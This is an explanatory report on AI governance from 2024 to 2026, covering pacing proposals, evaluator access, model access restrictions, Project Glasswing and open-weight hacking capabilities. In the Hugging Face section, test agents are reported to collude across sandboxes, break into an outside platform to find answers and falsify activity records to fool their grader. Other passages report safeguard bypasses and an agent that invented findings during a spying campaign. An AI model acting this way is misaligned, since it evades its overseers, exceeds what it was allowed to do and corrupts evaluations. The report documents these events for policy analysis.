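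Anthropic (2026) also cites practical difficulties in explaining the change. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, and expected this evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. But once its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer claim that the risk was low, and the results did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND considers it impossible at present to protect model weights against the most capable state hackers, and thinks this will probably require help from national-security agencies.

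Williams and Freund point out another defect in the old policy. It gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to spend heavily or stop.

They also object to the change on several grounds. A pause would have been a costly and therefore believable signal that Anthropic thought the danger serious, and might have pushed governments to act. A report in which Anthropic admits unacceptable risk and then defends releasing the model will not cause the same alarm. Companies that copied Anthropic's first policy may now follow it in weakening theirs. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports, with outside review only in narrow circumstances. If the real obstacle is collective action, the company should have been lobbying much harder for regulation.

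Williams and Freund first viewed version 3.0 negatively but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody will keep. They are probably right about the promise as it stood by 2026. But their defence also weakens the case for voluntary pledges in general, because the company best known for caution withdrew its strongest promise before it ever had to keep it.

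Anthropic later argued publicly for more regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that political institutions move far too slowly for a technology that in four years had gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. Many AI agents worked on the test tasks in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be isolated. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, the agents began to communicate through a software repository their sandboxes shared. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, because they expected to find some of the answers there. They also altered the records of their activity to fool the automated grader.

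OpenAI was the first to slow down. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that it was also slowing releases. The company held up training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

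*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about arranging a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. The company was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A pause in training can free chips for paying users, so pausing then might have hurt OpenAI less than pausing at another time.

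### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his essay the next day. Several days earlier, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a public warning that AI threatened humanity. Amodei gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face incident had occurred. The incident had done little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, so he did not treat it as one company's failure.

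He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm that it was safe, without halting training altogether. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access much like that of employees, as some bank supervisors have. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China.

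Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and a harder one still would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* says the last level is a full pause, and points out a weakness in Amodei's comparison of the speed limit with Cold War missile treaties. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where an AI is answering users' questions.

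Amodei also wanted the United States to keep its lead by maintaining chip controls and preventing Chinese laboratories from copying American models. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He argues that Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in models would become military domination when industry, energy and alliances also matter. This objection is stronger against the view that every month of the lead is vital than against the narrower fear of a rival with much better cyberweapons, since a few months of that advantage could do real damage.

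### The replies

Within two days Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had endorsed the essay. Altman promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis thought the essay pointed in the right direction and linked it to his company's proposal for an industry standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported independent auditing but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the technology.

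These endorsements required little, because nobody had to slow down until the others did. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should set its own pace. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that is ahead benefits if everyone stops where they are. But that motive does not rule out a real danger, and Karpf himself agreed that commercial competition could make AI's risks worse.

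President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The accord names no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day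 of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House accepted much of Amodei's first step but rejected the slowdown that step was meant to support.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators since the September essay, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The first essay named METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, as an example of a suitable evaluator.

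An evaluator inside the company can check things that an outsider reading a safety framework cannot, such as whether a training run really stopped or whether engineers skipped a test before a launch. But the companies still choose whom to admit and on what terms. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding has come from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where he led the work on version 3.0 of the scaling policy. He is married to Anthropic's president, who is Amodei's sister.

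These connections do not show that METR has been lenient with anyone. Amodei relied on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but that investigation concerned his main competitor. A critical report on Anthropic would be a better test of METR's independence. Evaluators will need a law to give them security comparable to that of a government bank supervisor, whom the bank cannot dismiss.

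### Antitrust law and joint restraint

American companies that agree with each other to stop training AI models may break the law, although any of them can stop on its own. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a bare agreement between competitors to limit output without weighing its benefits. Safety is a poor defence, as a society of engineers found in 1978 when it told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous structures. The court replied that the law does not allow defendants to argue that competition itself is unreasonable. Judges are more lenient towards technical standards and shared test methods, because they weigh the benefits of these against any harm to competition.

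Amodei therefore wanted an antitrust waiver so that laboratories could agree to limit the rate of progress. The Indian Express quotes Altman's view that companies need not wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work on safety. The two positions are compatible because a joint cap on how fast models improve probably needs a waiver, but embedded evaluators and common tests probably do not.

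Public statements in favour of slowing down carry less legal risk than private talks about pace, which could look like the start of an agreement. Anyone who sued over the public statements would need to show an agreement, not just similar opinions.

The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel in any case, because rich companies can afford heavy regulation and newcomers cannot. A law could reduce that problem by covering only the largest developers. But it would still protect the leaders from one another, and customers might wait longer and pay more for better products. Supporters of pacing have to argue that the gain in safety outweighs these drawbacks.

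### What had slowed by December

The clearest evidence of a slowdown came on 30 November, when Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company had decided that it could not yet provide the security and alignment that the next generation needed, where alignment means that a model's behaviour matches what people intend. No incident had prompted the delay.

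Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research.

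Outsiders cannot easily tell how much these measures changed. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader there wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another expected an employee to speak up if the pause were a sham. Embedded evaluators should be able to settle the question if Anthropic lets them see the original schedule and publish their findings.

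OpenAI's account of its own restraint is similar. OpenAI reports that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. Its leaders proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and cross each one only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. To measure capability they suggested perplexity, alongside other tests:

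perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ]

Here the model reads a text of N pieces, and pᵢ is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Lower scores are better: a model that always gives the right piece a probability of one-tenth scores 10, and a perfect predictor scores 1. The idea built on an essay OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

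Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that falls steadily as models improve. But Pachocki admits that it is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. The company has not said where the first threshold should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a laboratory that crossed it too soon.

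Amodei welcomed the measure but wants a law instead of an agreement between laboratories. Under his plan, government agencies or licensed testers could block the training or release of a dangerous model. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, compared with Anthropic's voluntary 14 days.

Both companies still released models. Anthropic updated its Mythos and Fable models during the autumn, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of users after its two-week pause. The known restraint so far consists mainly of short delays at these two companies.

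### American rivals and Chinese rivals

Developers often cite competition as their reason for not stopping, but they face both American and Chinese competitors, and their leads over the two differ in length. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If an American competitor is three months behind Anthropic, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead, compared with only 12–23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese companies.

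For a short delay, then, American companies' domestic competitors matter more than their Chinese ones. The US government could also require all American companies to wait. If they all waited six weeks, none would fall behind the others, and even on the Institute for Progress's estimate of a 6.5-month American lead over China, about five months would remain. Chinese laboratories might also slow down a little, since they would have fewer new American models to copy.

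Competition with China becomes the stronger reason to keep developing AI when a delay would last nearly as long as the American lead. A pause of a year or more could put Chinese developers ahead unless they paused too, and no American law can make them do so. Yet Trump cites rivalry with China to reject even a modest slowdown. His refusal leaves American companies without a rule that would end the race among them, so each can keep citing the others as a reason not to slow down.

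The argument against stopping alone applies to both rivalries, and a reader of StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, put it into illustrative numbers. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company builds it quickly, but only 60% if anyone else does. Dropping out leaves the world with the 60%. Staying in raises the chance only if

p × a > d

where p is the careful company's chance of getting there first, a is the difference its care makes (here 20 percentage points), and d is the harm it does by making everyone else hurry. With p at one-half, staying in helps only if d is below 10 points.

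Anthropic's case for competing depends on a leading company improving its competitors' practices a lot and speeding up the field only a little. Amodei thinks such a company can pull competitors towards better practices, partly because recruits choose employers on safety grounds. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and nobody has measured either effect. If the speed-up is large, a careful company makes matters worse by competing, even if its own models are the safest available.

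### The pledges so far

The companies with the most to lose have kept the easier promises. They have published frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed training at some cost. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. The companies have been much slower to protect their model weights, and no developer has yet had to keep a promise to stop indefinitely. The two Brown students matched GPT-2 within six months, but it is too early to say whether the 2026 delays have helped any competitor gain on Anthropic or OpenAI.

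Anthropic has given the most detailed account of how it used its time, including which staff it moved and which flaws it fixed. Its safeguards have probably made some misuse harder, since its classifiers block many dangerous requests and better security makes the weights harder to steal. Nobody can yet show that the delays prevented an accident like the one at Hugging Face or a worse one. The pledges do little about military use by a rival, except where they keep it from obtaining stolen weights. They have not removed the pressure to race, either. Anthropic still has competitors, and since its shares began trading on 19 November, it has also had public investors to satisfy.

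Neither company has said how much its delay cost. Anthropic also lost some trust when it dropped its promise to pause, and people who felt misled by the escape clause have reason to read its newer commitments closely. Amodei says "at least" six weeks, so the first check will come in January, when pretraining is due to begin.

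## Companies limit who may use their models, 2024–2026

A developer that keeps building more capable models can still choose who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic began by blocking customers in certain countries, especially China. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model from the public because it was very good at breaking into software.

### What a company can control, and when it loses control

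A company that runs a model on its own servers receives every request and can check who sent it. Customers give contact and payment details when they open an account. The company can compare these details with the location of the connection, ask businesses to name their owners, and require proof of identity for its most sensitive services. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations for a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its advanced models. Once customers have access, classifiers screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and staff look for suspicious patterns across accounts. A company can close the accounts involved or withdraw the model from everyone.

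The checks on identity and location are weaker than monitoring because they rely on details that the customer supplies, and a foreign intelligence service can supply false ones. Customers find it harder to disguise what they do with a model, but monitoring may take weeks to reveal a pattern.

Companies can't enforce these limits once a model's weights are public, because the copies run on other people's computers. A developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI also lists benefits of open weights. Users can keep their data private and adapt the model to their work, and no supplier can change or retire it. But this also means that no one can recall a dangerous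 model.

### Barring China and Chinese-owned companies

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China, but developers there had built products on its models. In June 2024 it told them it would block their access from 9 July. Chinese AI companies, including Zhipu and Alibaba, quickly offered incentives to customers who switched to their models. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its cloud service, said its eligible Chinese business customers would keep their access. The block therefore sent smaller developers to Chinese suppliers, while some larger companies lawfully kept using American models.

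Anthropic also excluded China, but a Chinese company could still sign up through a subsidiary in another country. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it does not serve. It argued that Chinese law could force such owners to share data with the state, and that they might use its Claude models to help the Chinese military or to train competing models. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

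In the same month, Anthropic detected a spying operation that its exclusion of China had not prevented. In November it disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes this as the first publicly reported cyberattack on such a scale that was largely autonomous. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the practical work, including finding weaknesses, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data, and people stepped in at only a few decision points. A few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The agent invented some of its findings, so the operators had to check its results.

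The operation shows both the weakness of a country ban and the value of monitoring. Anthropic had records of the group's requests, so it could close the accounts and warn the targets. Nobody would have had such records if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines. However, Anthropic is the main source on the operation, and it published little of its evidence for attributing it to China.

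### The distillation disputes

A laboratory can also use a stronger model for distillation, which means training its own model on answers collected by asking the stronger one millions of ordinary questions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

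In September Anthropic said it had disrupted further campaigns by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, according to VOA. OpenAI reported an attempt to extract the step-by-step reasoning that it hides from users, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. The White House claimed that Moonshot had built Kimi K3, released in July 2026, by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot told Chinese media that design changes, not distillation, explained the model's improvements.

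Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that some AI experts also doubt the White House's claim. The blogger thezvi takes a middle position in *On Kimi K3*, judging the model "somewhat distilled" and probably about six months behind the best closed models. The companies' logs, which outsiders have not been able to examine, are good evidence that somebody collected answers on a large scale. They are much weaker evidence of how much the answers improved any particular model, because a laboratory can discard most of what it collects or learn a lot from a small, well-chosen part.

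The law also appears unclear, since Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that mass collection of model outputs through false accounts is illegal. The practice already breaks the companies' terms of use, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it in 2026. Chinese developers can fairly reply that American companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. That is a strong answer to the complaint about unfair competition, but not to the security concern that distillation passes on a model's abilities without its safeguards.

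Better detection of distillation may slow Chinese laboratories' next round of models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told VOA that measures against distillation will affect these laboratories sooner than limits on rented computing power will. Laboratories use other models' answers mainly in post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks, so losing those answers would delay minor updates first.

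### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The country bans applied to all of a company's models, including harmless ones. Anthropic later restricted one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of one skill. On 7 April 2026, it announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available and would give selected defenders access through its Project Glasswing programme.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

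The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, where automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Maintainers had fixed the flaws described here before the announcement.

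For flaws that had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash does not reveal the document, but anyone who later sees the document can confirm that it matches. Anthropic could therefore prove afterwards what it had known in April without helping attackers in the meantime. In 1940, American physics journals had solved the same problem by recording the date each withheld paper arrived.

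By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on that organisation could affect more than 100 million people.

Finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them. Someone has to confirm each report, tell the maintainer, and write and test a patch, which Anthropic called the new bottleneck. Customers then have to install the patch, which has typically taken weeks or months, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. Historically, attackers have exploited only 5–6% of known flaws, partly because writing an exploit took an expert a long time. Mythos Preview removed much of that work.

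Just Security reports that, despite the restriction, at least one group had gained unauthorised access to the model through one of Anthropic's vendors by mid-May. This was less damaging than a theft of the weights, since a company can shut intruders out of a model it hosts. But every partner and supplier with access gives intruders another possible route to the model, and Anthropic was about to quadruple the number of partners. It required new partners to meet its security standards before they received access.

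On 6 October Anthropic replaced its single list of partners with three access tiers. Security professionals can apply for the tier that suits their work, and those who qualify can use the company's most capable models with fewer automatic blocks. Glasswing's members moved to a tier called Specialized Access. By then Anthropic was limiting who could have safeguards removed as much as who could use the models, which let it sell similar abilities more widely.

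### How much time the restriction bought

Anthropic's lead over its closest American competitor lasted only weeks. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same spring and found that it solved 71.4% of the hardest set of hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. But OpenAI ran a similar programme for approved defenders, so access to models this capable remained restricted. How long the defenders' head start would last depended more on when somebody would publish the weights of a comparable model.

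Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the first serious candidate. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it before Moonshot released the weights. They published their findings on 23 July as the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages. Kimi K3 made some progress on many of them but never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

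The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model until then. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so success does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. The evaluators turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

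Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish this simulated attack, in April. Less than four months later, an open-weight model could occasionally finish it too, but it was still far behind at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A model trained on another model's answers learns little about subjects the other model won't discuss, and American companies block many hacking requests.

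If that protected the exploit-writing skill, it did so only briefly. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on the Chrome test (12%), against 56 for Mythos Preview (14%). Chance could easily account for the difference.

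| Open-weight model | Test | Closed models at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months |
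| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Anthropic's comparison on the Chrome flaws | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4–5 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Epoch AI's index of hacking tests | The best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |

The last two rows conflict. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6–7 months earlier, which would be January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The index combines several tests, so GLM-5.3 may have matched Mythos Preview at exploiting browser flaws but remained behind on other tasks. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to present a Chinese competitor's free model as dangerous. But in September CAISI, which has no such interest, also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to Fasano and colleagues. In July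 CAISI had placed GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, about level with Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, which agrees with AISI's result on short tasks.

The restriction thus gave defenders about four to five months before anyone could download a model with much of the same skill, and somewhat longer before one fully matched it. In June, Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 appeared less than three months later. AISI found that the gap between open and closed models in hacking ability had already shrunk from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026.

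The best closed models have since moved further ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a better-protected simulated network in every completed run, though AISI had not planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, anyone may be able to download a model with this ability in the first half of 2027. But AISI warns that past gaps do not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

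### Zhipu's two-week restriction

Zhipu let approved security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks before releasing the weights under a licence that allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This was a shorter version of what Anthropic had done, and it shows that a Chinese company recognised the danger. Two weeks is long enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but far too short for most organisations to install the fixes.

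The safeguards Zhipu built into the model were also weak. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64–100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Attackers can also run such models cheaply. In AISI's simulated network attack, a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

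Defenders benefit from cheap open models too. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, considers this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its methods in a week as a criminal gang can. Papadatos's argument is stronger for organisations with old equipment and few technical staff, but Delangue's holds for a company like Hugging Face, which has expert staff and could not count on an invitation from Anthropic.

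Semafor argues that governments could not enforce a ban on open models and should prepare for a world in which anyone can run powerful ones without safeguards. The US government has so far done little about open models. A voluntary White House framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities covers some closed models but reportedly no open ones, even though nobody can recall an open model after its release.

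### Who should choose the defenders?

Many of the objections to Glasswing concern the power of Anthropic, a private American company, to decide which of the world's banks, hospitals and governments could look for their own weaknesses first. Just Security reports that European governments asked why Anthropic should make decisions that so affected their security. The US government also influenced the choice and reportedly resisted Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 organisations. Anthropic has acknowledged the problem and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work, but it still runs the October programme itself.

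The strongest defence of letting a company choose which defenders got access is that nobody else could have acted in time. No government had a process for choosing them in April, and waiting for one would have used up much of a head start that lasted less than five months. This argument justifies the first selection better than later ones. In June 2026 the US government ordered restrictions on two of Anthropic's newer models, and customers in allied countries lost access without warning. Foreign users who distrust a company to decide who gets access may therefore not prefer to have a government decide.

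A second complaint is that the programme protected those who were already well protected. Apple and Google have some of the best security teams in the world, while schools, small hospitals and local utilities often cannot afford any. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need such tools, but about 200 organisations had access after the June expansion. The reply is that a school can benefit from a fix to its operating system without having access to the model. But it still has to install the fix, and it may use old software that nobody updates. Just Security expects many such organisations to move to cloud services run by a few large companies, which would make them safer but more dependent.

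Anthropic also had commercial reasons to call its model dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI companies, which need enormous sums from investors, mix product announcements with warnings that spread "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt". In March, Anthropic accidentally made a draft announcement public, and Fortune revealed the model's existence. Shares in several security companies then fell by 5–11% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Two of those companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, became launch partners. Four other partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. Once the free credits ran out, members could keep using the model at Anthropic's full price.

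These interests are a good reason to check the company's claims, and outsiders have checked the main ones. AISI found that the model was clearly more capable than its predecessors, and maintainers repaired flaws the model reported, which indicates that those flaws were real. In Mosk's comparison, firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, which also suggests a real effect. A good motive and a commercial one can lead to the same decision. It will be harder to judge a case in which restricting a model costs the company a lot and brings it no publicity.

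### What the limits achieved

American companies and their partners mostly complied with the purpose limits, and OpenAI adopted similar ones even though it competes with Anthropic for the same customers. Compliance with the country bans was much worse. The accused Chinese laboratories had the most to lose by obeying, because they would have given up a useful tool and a source of training data. They also had no colleagues or courts to fear if they broke an American company's terms.

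Anthropic's partners used the time to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, a more concrete result than most earlier restraints produced. Nobody has published how many of the repairs reached the computers that needed them. The head start did little good for flaws that users had not repaired by August.

The limits on Mythos Preview were aimed mainly at misuse by criminals and other outsiders, and they probably prevented some. A public release in April without strong safeguards would have given attackers the model while all those flaws were still unfixed. The limits also hindered Chinese state hackers for a few months, but the 2025 spying operation had shown that such groups could get into hosted models. The limits may have intensified the race, because Chinese and Russian companies could not use the model to protect themselves and had to assume that American agencies might use it against them.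 One Chinese analyst compared his country's position to sharpening swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". Just Security expects such fears to make Chinese laboratories try harder to catch up, but thinks they also give Beijing a reason to negotiate.

Anthropic gave up some Chinese revenue and the early public sales of its best model, and spent up to $100 million on free access. The restrictions also harmed honest users outside the programme, including security researchers whose legitimate requests the classifiers blocked and foreign companies with no connection to any government's hackers.

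## The US order restricting two AI models, June 2026

Anthropic decided for itself who could use Mythos Preview, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forbade the company to give foreigners access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. The government had already applied export controls to the chips that train AI, but the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it had never before used them to control access to a model.

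### From voluntary review to shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. According to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other trusted partners. Trump added that this part of the order did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

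Before the invitation, every major American developer had agreed to let the government test its models, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. US and British officials had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the release. A person close to the company said the US government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

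Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and wrote a report, which the government learned of. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the order. Anthropic switched off both models for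 all customers that night.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with others to follow |

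### Why a rule on nationality reached everyone

Anthropic could have blocked connections from particular countries, though imperfectly. But Lutnick's order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, defined as anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A Canadian programmer in Seattle needed a licence that an American colleague at the next desk did not, though their connections would look identical to Anthropic. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

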